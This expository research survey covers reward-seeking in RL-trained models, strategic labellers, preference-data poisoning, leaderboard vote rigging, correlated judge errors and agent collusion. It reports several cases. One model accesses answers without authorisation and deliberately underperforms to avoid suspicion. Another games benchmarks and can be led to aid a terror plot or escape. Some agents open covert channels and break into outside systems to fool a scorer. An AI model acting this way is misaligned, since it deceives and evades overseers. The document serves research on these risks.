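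They changed these beliefs by training copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents indicated that the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, the list comprehension, while users prefer explicit loops. For another copy they indicated the reverse. The documents described only preferences and never showed a model acting on them. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

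R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The researchers made the two preferences conflict because, in earlier trials, models that learned only one party's preference tended to infer that the others shared it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. In three other kinds of coding task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader instead, possibly because the original model already did.

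The researchers trained 36 copies of each of the four o3 checkpoints, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew over o3's training, whether the grader was paired with the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

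The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Belief about the grader | Early checkpoint breaks promise | Late checkpoint breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

In each condition, OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed honesty was rewarded. The gap in log-odds was about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. Using log-odds prevents rates near 0% or 100% from compressing the comparison. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

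The late checkpoint passes the test of agency applied earlier to the sponsor, because its behaviour changes when it believes that something else will earn the reward. It also has knowledge of the proxy, which a policy that merely overproduces long answers may lack. However, its gain is still the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition doesn't separate terminal reward-seeking, which treats approval as an end, from instrumental reward-seeking, which uses approval to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Only instrumental reward-seeking would make the policy an exploiting agent under the criterion. Detecting it would require changing the model's beliefs about what a high score leads to, but this experiment changed its beliefs about what earns a high score.

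Their examples also show that an apparent sacrifice is hard to interpret. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's stated one because it thought graders would reward this choice. In another example, taken from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Being caught could have lost it the whole score, so the model may have given up part of its score only to protect the rest.

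The rise during training was seen in a single run of one model family. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but found no rise. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, or at least not at a level this method can detect. Rewarding models for cheating did increase reward-seeking in two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

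### Why reward-seeking might spread

A trait can become more common in training even if the reward function never refers to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) predicts such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation makes a trait's growth proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward. If a share p of responses shows the trait, and these responses earn d more reward on average than the rest, the covariance is

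p(1 − p)d.

With d = 0.2, a trait that half the responses show has a covariance of 0.05. If only 1% show it, the covariance is about 0.002 and the trait spreads about 25 times more slowly. If none do, it can't spread. In a simulation with a small policy, each action had a hidden quality that determined its reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation tracked both curves closely.

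*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking. In its toy model, a policy can approach each task either by reasoning about the reward or by using a task-specific skill, and it gets better at whichever approach it uses more. On a single task, reasoning about the reward becomes the dominant approach if it starts out more successful or improves faster. Training on many different tasks gives it a further advantage if skill at working out what a grader rewards carries over between tasks. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to become dominant.

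The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that the two approaches share no skills. One commenter objected that generality doesn't identify reward-seeking, since arithmetic is also useful across many tasks.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues develop a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which expresses the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities. They checked it against several reinforcement learning pipelines, and they offer the measurements as a shared way to test the qualitative arguments that still dominate discussion of how traits spread.

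A theory of this kind can explain why later o3 checkpoints focused more on the grader, but selection by reward does not depend on motive. If 1% of responses come from reasoning that treats approval as an end, another 1% come from reasoning that treats it as a way to avoid modification, and both earn the same reward, then both kinds of reasoning have the same covariance with reward. *Physics of RL* deliberately groups the two together. It also calls reward-seeking a necessary condition for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to protect a different goal. A commenter doubted this, suggesting that a system could behave deceptively to pursue its own goal without thinking about reward. Another replied that a system trying to keep training from changing its goals would have to reason about how training rewards it.

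The two motives could lead to different behaviour where no score is at stake. The blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment, published in August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated on benchmarks in dozens of ways, but it was no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet, but the researchers could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. This looks more like a policy that pursues scores than one that uses them for something else, although a policy with a hidden goal might also have refused if it suspected a test.

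## Which testbeds contain evaluators with aims of their own?

A human labeller, unlike a gold model, can gain from a wrong proxy, because the policy may also affect the labeller. Suppose the booking app learns from its own users and gives them all the same recommendations. A user who wants more noodle bars then has a reason to label them as better than they are. Such a user is a strategic evaluator, a labeller or judge who reports whatever serves their own payoff.

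*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of labellers with aims of their own. Each of k labellers has a reward function that is a weighted sum of a response's features, and labeller i's weights form a vector θ_i. Every labeller receives a fixed set of n pairs of responses and marks one response in each pair as better. An honest labeller's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights. A strategic labeller answers as if they had other weights, chosen to steer the final policy. The true reward is the average return across all k labellers.

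A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by lying, whatever the others report. If J_i is labeller i's true expected return from the final policy, this means that for every labeller

J_i(policy from i's honest labels and the others' labels) ≥ J_i(policy from any false labels by i and the same labels by the others).

A method is ε-strategyproof if a labeller can gain at most ε by lying. The definition applies to the weights behind the labels rather than to single answers, because someone who changes one answer may just be correcting a mistake.

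This model contains all four parts of adversarial Goodhart: the labeller is a second agent, has a goal that differs from the average, knows how the method combines labels, and can influence the result by labelling. All the labels arrive before training starts, so the proxy is fixed while the policy learns, as in the loan applicant case.

### A lie that pays

One existing method, max-min RLHF, looks for the policy that is best for the worst-off labeller. Kleine Buening and colleagues show with a small example that it isn't strategyproof. In terms of the booking app, suppose the method must choose between two restaurants, each scored for food and quiet. Restaurant a scores (1/2, 1/2). Restaurant b has better food but is noisy, so it scores (3/4, 0).

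Labeller 1 cares only about food, so θ_1 = (1, 0). Labeller 2 cares about both equally, so θ_2 = (1/2, 1/2). Restaurant a gives each of them a return of 1/2, while b gives 3/4 to labeller 1 and 3/8 to labeller 2. With honest labels, the method picks a, because a's lower return is 1/2 and b's is 3/8.

Labeller 1 now answers as if they hated quiet, with weights (1, −1). By these labels, a is worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 to labeller 1, and b is still worth 3/4. The lower reported return is 0 for a and 3/8 for b, so the method picks b. Labeller 1's true return rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

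The manipulation lowered the worst-off labeller's return from 1/2 to 3/8, so the method failed by its own standard. But the manipulation also raised the average return from 1/2 to 9/16, which is an improvement in average welfare, the true reward in the rest of the analysis.

In a companion example, the method maximises the average return and labeller 2 cares only about quiet. The same lie again changes the choice from a to b, but this time the average return falls.

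| Labeller 2's true weights | Labeller 1's report | Choice | Return to labeller 1 | Return to labeller 2 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | Honest | a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | False | b | 3/4 | 3/8 | 9/16 |
| (0, 1) | Honest | a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | False | b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

Labeller 1 gains a quarter of a point in both cases. A labeller's gain from a lie therefore doesn't show that anyone else was worse off overall, so an experiment has to measure the gain and the effect on others separately.

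The harm can be much larger. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeller can make the method that maximises average welfare almost arbitrarily bad. Their construction uses a feature that no one cares about. Suppose there are eleven labellers and the method allows weights of up to 10. Labeller 1 gives music a weight of 1, and the other ten give food a weight of 1. Restaurant a scores 0.99 for food and 0 for everything else. Restaurant b scores 0.1 for music, 0.995 for the colour of its awning, and 0 for food.

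If the labels are honest, the method picks *a*, which has a total return of 9.9. If labeller 1 pretends to care only about awnings, with a weight of 10, *b* has a reported total of 9.95 and the method picks it instead. The true total return is then 0.1, all of which goes to labeller 1. By lying, labeller 1 gains 0.1 and reduces each of the others' returns by almost 1.

A labeller can claim a weight of 10 even though they only mark one response in each pair as better, because the method uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. Under this model, a labeller almost always picks an option that leads by ten points, so Labeller 1 can exaggerate by choosing the better awning every time.

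### Why honesty has a price

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can be both strategyproof and good for average welfare. In the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, however many labels it has.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. The theorem states that if a voting rule can elect at least three different candidates and is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting a ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Any election can be rewritten as a labelling problem with one prompt and one response per candidate. Each labeller values their favourite response at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and the rest at close to 0. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof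 voting rule, so it must either follow one labeller or produce at most two of the responses.

If the method always follows one of ten labellers, it may pick a response worth 1 in total over one worth almost 10. This happens when that labeller's favourite is everyone else's last choice and that labeller's second choice is everyone else's favourite. If the method only ever picks one of two responses, both may be worth almost nothing to anyone.

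Adding chance to the voting rule doesn't help. A later version of the theorem covers such rules and allows only mixtures of dictatorships and two-candidate rules. If each of the ten labellers has a different favourite but all share a second choice, that second choice is worth almost 10 in total. A dictator picked at random chooses their own favourite, which is worth about 1.

### The median as a remedy

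Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the problem, and then propose a method called the pessimistic median. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's own answers, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. Choose the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable of those medians.

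Suppose three diners give spicy food weights of −1, 0.2 and 3. The median is 0.2, so the app favours spicy food. If the first diner reports −100 instead of −1, the median is still 0.2. The average, however, drops from about 0.7 to about −32, so an app that used the average would switch to mild food. The first diner could move the median only by claiming to like spicy food, which would not help them.

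This argument holds only if the policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. If all the spicy restaurants are also noisy, a diner who hates noise may gain by lying about spice. Formally, the average feature values of all the available policies must fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. The choice between restaurants a and b violates this assumption, because better food comes only with more noise. The method also assumes that every labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it needs a record of who gave each label.

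Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can change the sign of a median. With d features and n labels per person, a labeller can gain at most an amount of order κ√(d/n) by lying, ignoring logarithms. Quadrupling the labels per person halves this bound. The factor κ measures how well the labelled pairs cover every policy that a lie might produce. Standard RLHF guarantees need good coverage only of the best policy.

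If all the labellers are honest, the loss in average welfare is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term also has a factor for coverage. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second unless each of them also provides more labels. The same bound holds if the labellers exaggerate in a direction they really favour, since this only makes it harder for estimation errors to reverse the sign.

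The first term depends on the median being close to the average, but the two can differ. If nine diners give spicy food a weight of 0.1 and the tenth gives it −5, the median is 0.1 but the average is −0.41. Adding more diners with the same split wouldn't shrink this gap, so the convergence result seems to need a population without such lopsided preferences.

The paper reports no experiments. It proves what a strategic labeller could gain, but it doesn't train a policy on anyone's false labels.

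### When lying stops paying

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies only how to combine preferences, not how to estimate them. Its main example of a strategyproof rule is the random dictatorship, which picks a labeller at random for each query and answers as that person would. Labellers have no reason to lie, because their answer matters only if they are picked, and then it decides the outcome. A single model can reproduce this lottery by, for example, giving the first response 70% of the time if 70% of the labellers prefer it.

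They also prove that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof if labellers answer without random error and the training queries resemble those in use. This seems to contradict a point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which cites work showing that standard reward modelling combines labels much like a Borda count, where an option earns a point for every comparison it wins, and can give annotators a reason to lie.

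The two results differ in what happens after the labelling. Suppose five people compare three restaurants. Three of them rank the restaurants A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. With honest labels, A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none. If the two people who prefer B falsely label C as better than A, A wins only 6 and B has the highest score with 7. A policy that optimises the score would then switch from A to B, so these two people would get the restaurant they prefer by lying.

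A model that only reproduces the share of votes would still choose A over B 60% of the time. The lie would also make it choose C over A 40% of the time, which neither liar wants. In this example, lying helps the liars only because the policy optimises the proxy.

In theory, the random dictatorship can fall arbitrarily far short of the best total welfare, because it usually follows a mild majority preference even when a few people care a great deal about the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the rules on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last with 2,387 annotators. The strategyproof rule lost only a limited share of the best welfare, because the extreme pattern did not occur in these datasets. This suggests that ensuring honesty may reduce welfare much less in practice than in the theoretical worst case. The comparison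 treated everyone's choices as sincere, so it doesn't show how much people would lie under the other rules.

### Workers who want influence

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) includes a proposal to pay labellers to be honest. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) rewards them with influence instead. In each of many rounds, labellers report the probability that one response is better than another. The system later learns which response users preferred, and it gives more weight to labellers who have been accurate. Labellers want as much total weight as possible.

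A badly designed rule rewards exaggeration. In an example from the later paper *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), a worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, which is either 0 or 1, a weight of 0.5 for a report within 0.5 of it, and nothing otherwise. A worker who believes the probability of a 1 is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 for reporting that honestly and 0.6 for claiming 0.8.

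Their own rule multiplies a worker's weight after each round by

1 − α × (average squared error),

where α sets how quickly the weights change. The worker who believes 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 with an honest report. Reporting 0.8 raises this to 0.28, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.4. Honesty therefore gives the highest expected weight. This depends on the exact form of the rule. A standard alternative called Hedge multiplies the weight by exp(−η × squared error), and with one prompt and η = 1 the same worker would do best to report about 0.68.

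Hao and Duan prove that their system's regret relative to the most accurate labeller grows only as √T over T rounds, so the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. Simple averaging has regret of order T because it keeps weighting all labellers equally. The median can also fail in their game, because labellers want the system to select their own report and may all converge on the same arbitrary number. A rule that makes honesty nearly optimal for people who care about the final policy can fail with people who care about influence, so a test of a defence against strategic evaluators has to specify what those evaluators want.

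The simulation in the 2024 paper used randomly generated preferences and outcomes. The 2026 paper includes a more informative experiment. Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to judge whether radio channels were busy or idle. The workers were radio sensors of varying quality, and a dataset of about 500,000 transmissions recorded the true state of each channel. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers combined the workers' reports, fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples and tested it on another 5,000. They counted how often the fine-tuned model was right when the original GPT-2 was wrong.

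The model trained with Hao and Duan's weighting rule did best in every comparison, and the median came second. Performance got worse over time under Hedge and under a method that infers the truth from agreement among workers. Hao and Duan attribute the decline to strategic misreporting. The agreement method is easy to game, because a worker who copies the majority appears reliable whether or not the majority is right. Hao and Duan don't specify in the main text how they generated the misreports. Some of the difference between the rules could also come from how well each one weights honest reports, and separating the two effects would require running each rule with honest workers.

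This GPT-2 experiment comes close to a testbed for adversarial Goodhart. It trains a policy on the workers' reports, measures the result against a known truth, and assumes the workers have a payoff of their own. But that payoff is weight or money and doesn't depend on what the model learns about the channels, so a sensor that exaggerated would make the model less accurate only as a side effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the same distinction. The labellers in their theory care about the final policy, but their theory includes no training run.

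The weighting rule also needs someone to check the reports afterwards. For road traffic, Hao and Duan suggest using California's network of nearly 40,000 in-road detectors, which provides data after a delay. If the check is wrong with probability at most ε, the worker's best lie differs from their true belief by at most ε. There is no such detector for checking whether a joke is funny. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older peer prediction methods, which pay people according to how their answers relate to those of others and can encourage honesty even when the true answer is unknown.

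### Strategic labels and corrupted labels

Another body of work, which Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast with their own, assumes that an adversary has altered a fraction ε of the training samples. The adversary can reverse preference labels and, in some versions, also change the responses. The method has to perform acceptably under any such alterations, including ones that benefit no one.

The corruption model limits the number of false labels, while the strategic model restricts people's motives for giving them. Suppose 100 people provide 100 labels each. If one of them is strategic, at most 1% of the labels are false, and a method that tolerates ε = 1% works whatever that person's aims are. If all 100 exaggerate a little, any label could be false and the corruption guarantee no longer applies. The pessimistic median could still do well, because its guarantee isn't weakened when people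 exaggerate in a direction they really favour.

Suppose the sponsor who earns a fee whenever the policy picks response C joins the labellers. A strategyproof method gives the sponsor no reason to lie, but their honest labels would still favour C, the worst response. The fee even counts towards the true reward in the model, because the true reward is the average of all the labellers' payoffs and the labellers are assumed to represent the population. A designer who cares only about the quality of the responses would have to exclude the fee from the score, and strategyproofness would then guarantee nothing about how well the policy does. The median would limit the damage by giving the sponsor no more influence than any other labeller.

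### Poisoned preference data

In studies of data poisoning, an attacker adds false preference labels or reverses existing ones to make the trained model behave in a particular way. Rando and Tramèr were among the first to demonstrate this on large language models, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists several later experiments. In many of them, the attacker plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

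The attacker's aim can be trivial or dangerous. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a malicious annotator reverses labels so that the trained policy writes unusually long responses to prompts that begin with a trigger word. In one experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the attacker wants the reward model to prefer compliance with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The researchers then use the same poisoned data to train the policy.

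Poisoning a small share of the labels can be enough to change a model's behaviour. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study of direct preference optimisation in which poisoning 0.5% of the data, which would be 150 pairs in a dataset of 30,000, planted a harmful backdoor. The benchmark PoisonBench tested a range of models and found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the effect on behaviour. On the usual reading, going from 1% to 2% adds about as much as going from 5% to 10%, so the first few poisoned labels matter most.

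Theoretical work suggests that some attacks are harder. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Nika and colleagues found that an attacker who adds false comparisons to an honest dataset may need a large number of them to mislead the training. The two findings are probably compatible. Honest labellers never saw the prompts that trigger a backdoor, so their labels don't contradict it, but an attacker who wants to change ordinary responses has to outweigh all the honest labels about them.

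The rarity of the trigger also makes a backdoor hard to detect with a true reward. If no ordinary test prompt contains the trigger, the average gold score may not fall. An experimenter has to score prompts that contain the trigger separately, which requires knowing or guessing it.

Poisoning experiments come closer to adversarial Goodhart than refitting experiments because someone deliberately makes the proxy wrong. The attacker resembles the sponsor who has access to the proxy for one afternoon. But the researchers choose the attacker's aim, and no one profits when a policy writes too much. If long answers stopped being profitable, a real attacker would choose another target, but the poisoned dataset would stay the same. The experiments therefore measure how vulnerable a training method is, but not who would have a reason to exploit it.

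*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that some reinforcement learning scores responses with fixed rules, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. This training doesn't use labellers, so an attacker has no preference labels to poison. The rules can still be wrong, but an attacker would have to find the error or tamper with the rules.

### Votes on public leaderboards

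Public rankings of language models give companies a real reason to want votes that their models didn't earn, because a high rank brings attention and customers. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by the resulting scores.

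*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated such an attack on past votes. The simplest strategy was to vote only in battles that included the favoured model, but strategies that also used other battles worked better. Votes in those other battles can help because the Bradley–Terry model estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two rivals can change the favoured model's rank.

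*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested an attack that requires no false votes and only changes which prompts people vote on. The researchers found the language in which a model ranked highest relative to its rivals, then added up to 10,000 copies of existing votes from battles in that language, or about 10% of the dataset.

Suppose model A has won 49% of its 10,000 battles against model B, but wins 65% of those in Finnish. Another 1,000 battles in Finnish, all judged honestly, would bring A's total to 5,550 wins out of 11,000, or just over 50%, and move A above B in the ranking. Like the landlord who let seafront sites only to favoured restaurants, the manipulator leaves the scoring rule alone and selects the cases that it scores. If researchers later reuse the site's prompts to test new models offline, those results will also favour models similar to A.

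A leaderboard has no true reward to measure the harm against. Researchers can compare a ranking before and after an attack, but the earlier ranking is also a proxy, and no mixture of languages is obviously correct. If Finnish speakers had been underrepresented among the site's visitors, the extra battles might even have made the ranking fairer, though the company behind A would have gained either way.

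## When do several evaluators collude, and when do they merely err alike?

Designers often have several judges score each response, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This doesn't work if the judges are all wrong about the same responses, which can happen through collusion or correlated error. Collusion is coordination between agents for a shared payoff at the expense of the designer's goal. Correlated error is the tendency of judges to make the same mistakes without coordination or a payoff, often because they learned from similar data.

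Suppose that three language models check the booking app's choices, and that the app earns its reward only if all three approve. If the models all learned about restaurants from the same travel blogs, all three may overrate a sea view. Or the companies that run them may have agreed to approve seafront restaurants and split a commission from the owners. In both cases the app learns to book seafront restaurants that serve bad fish, but the companies collude only in the second. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, treating collusion as a failure that depends on the agents' incentives and listing correlated failures among risks that are largely independent of incentives.

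### How much agreement is worth

Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of bad answers. If their errors coincide, all three accept the same 10%, and the second and third judges catch nothing the first one misses. Three colluding judges could also accept the same 10%, or any higher share they agreed on, so we can't tell from agreement alone whether judges are colluding.

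A joint rate above 10% wouldn't show whether the judges colluded either. The share of bad answers that all three judges accept can't exceed the share that the strictest judge accepts, so a joint rate of 40% means every judge now accepts at least 40%. The judges may have started colluding after someone measured the original 10%, or the bad answers may have become harder to spot.

Real judges usually fall between independence and full overlap. If two judges each have an error rate e, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

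e² + ρ e(1 − e).

With e = 10% and ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%, compared with 1% for independent judges. For a panel of n judges, researchers often convert the average correlation into an effective number of independent votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This number can't exceed 1/ρ however large the panel is, so judges with an average correlation of 0.5 never count for more than two independent votes. It measures how much independent information the panel has about the average error rate, and doesn't directly predict how often a majority will be right.

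*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the errors of judges that choose the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) measured those of a panel that checks product data for online shops.

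| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three judges in the last row were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different companies may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the average error correlation was 0.42 among frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *SynthAVE* found a clearer difference, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, because the correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

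Correlated errors can look like collusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to benchmark questions. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between the models. An undisclosed common origin would explain this better than coordination, since neither model had anything to gain from matching the other's mistakes.

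### Judges that gain nothing from their errors

A policy can find the errors that judges share, even if the judges have no stake in the outcome. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own judgements. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and judged whether each answer was correct. Direct preference optimisation then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou checked the final answers against the known solutions, which neither the judge nor the training used.

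After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers to test problems, up from 72%. About 20% were correct, almost the same share as before, so acceptance exceeded accuracy by about 74 percentage points. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. When the model could reason at length, it got most problems right and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap barely changed.

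Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 89% of them after training, up from 65% before, and judges from other model families, Llama and Gemma, also accepted more. So although the model judged its own answers, the increase was not just the model favouring itself.

Zhou then formed a panel of one Qwen, one Llama and one Gemma judge, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did. In the run that Zhou describes in most detail, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The average after training was 65% over three runs.

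Multiplying the three judges' individual error rates gives what independent judges would have passed in the same run.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma | All three, if independent | All three, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 48% | 76% | 24% | 44% |
| After training | 91% | 57% | 92% | 47% | 55% |

The judges' errors overlapped both before and after training, but the rate at which they all accepted a wrong answer rose mostly because each judge became easier to fool. After training, the panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have accepted about 497. A joint error rate can therefore rise above the one measured earlier without collusion.

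Training the policy on the panel's verdicts raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. The error rate of a larger judge that had played no part in training also rose, from 56% to 85%. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for another group of evaluators, whose combined reward kept rising while accuracy on the same kind of problem fell.

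Making the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was given removed most of these errors. With this procedure it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the solution. The judge could solve most of these problems, so its mistakes came from looking at a plausible answer first. This procedure works only if the judge can do the task and can check the answer for an exact match.

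Judges might also agree because they can see what others think. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the same answer from 1 to 5 twice, once alone and once alongside the views of six invented people, who were all right, all wrong or evenly split.

On questions about common misconceptions, a Mistral judge tended to give higher ratings when the six people were all right and lower ratings when they were all wrong. Gemma, Llama and two GPT judges did the opposite, and Qwen's ratings hardly changed. The answer being rated was the same both times, so the difference can only come from how the judge reacted to the six opinions. Showing a panel the same opinions therefore needn't make its members agree, and could make them disagree more. But the six people were answering the question themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how judges respond to each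 other's scores. The judges also had no payoff, and no policy was trained on their ratings.

### Coalitions with a payoff

To study collusion, an experimenter has to give a group something to gain. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, did this with teams of language model agents that schedule meetings, assign software jobs or transfer hospital patients. Each agent controls some of the choices, and the researchers can compute the team's joint reward F for any combination of them. A coalition is collusive to degree Δ if

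F(reference outcome) − F(outcome with the coalition's choices) ≥ Δ,

where the reference is what the team achieves in normal operation.

Two agents who made an honest mistake would also satisfy this inequality, so Nakamura and colleagues also measure who benefits. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus that of the members. If outsiders could each have earned 0.3 more and members only 0.1 more, the advantage is 0.2. The researchers also have a language model rate the agents' messages for signs of collusion.

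The researchers tested 19 models, giving two agents on each team a secret channel. Compared with teams without the channel, the coalition's advantage rose in 15 models when the pair was instructed to maximise its own combined reward, and in 11 without that instruction. The second result is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion, because about half the models would show a rise by chance if the channel had no effect. The extra room to communicate could also help the pair do well without any bad intent. The message ratings rose by at least one point in only two of the uninstructed models.

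Some coalitions planned in their messages to collude but didn't act on the plan. Others lacked the means. In the hospital task, coalitions did better when they included the agent that allocates supplies. In all of these experiments, the true reward is known and the coalition has a payoff of its own, but its members are workers who don't score anyone, and no policy learns from them.

### Agents that approve each other's work

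Agents sometimes coordinate against a scorer without being told to. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation turned a package repository into a message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that they were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to pass tasks that had no solution. The coordination in this incident was among the agents being tested rather than among evaluators.

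Luo and colleagues' own experiment uses a game designed by Shi and colleagues, in which agents evaluate each other. In each of ten episodes, two agents solve separate tasks and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of its peer's work. The logs are thousands of characters long, but the agents can send only about a thousand, so the rules always require them to reject.

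The game pays 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth about the work, whether or not the agent saw the log. If the peer's work is correct with probability p, an agent that accepts expects 10p points from its verdict. An agent that rejects is right only when the work is wrong, so it expects 10(1 − p). Accepting pays more when

10p > 10(1 − p), or p > 1/2.

In the experiment, p was about 0.87, so accepting was worth 8.7 points and obeying the rule was worth only 1.3. The reward is a proxy that leaves out the designers' demand for evidence, and both agents gain from this omission because the points for each verdict count towards both their totals.

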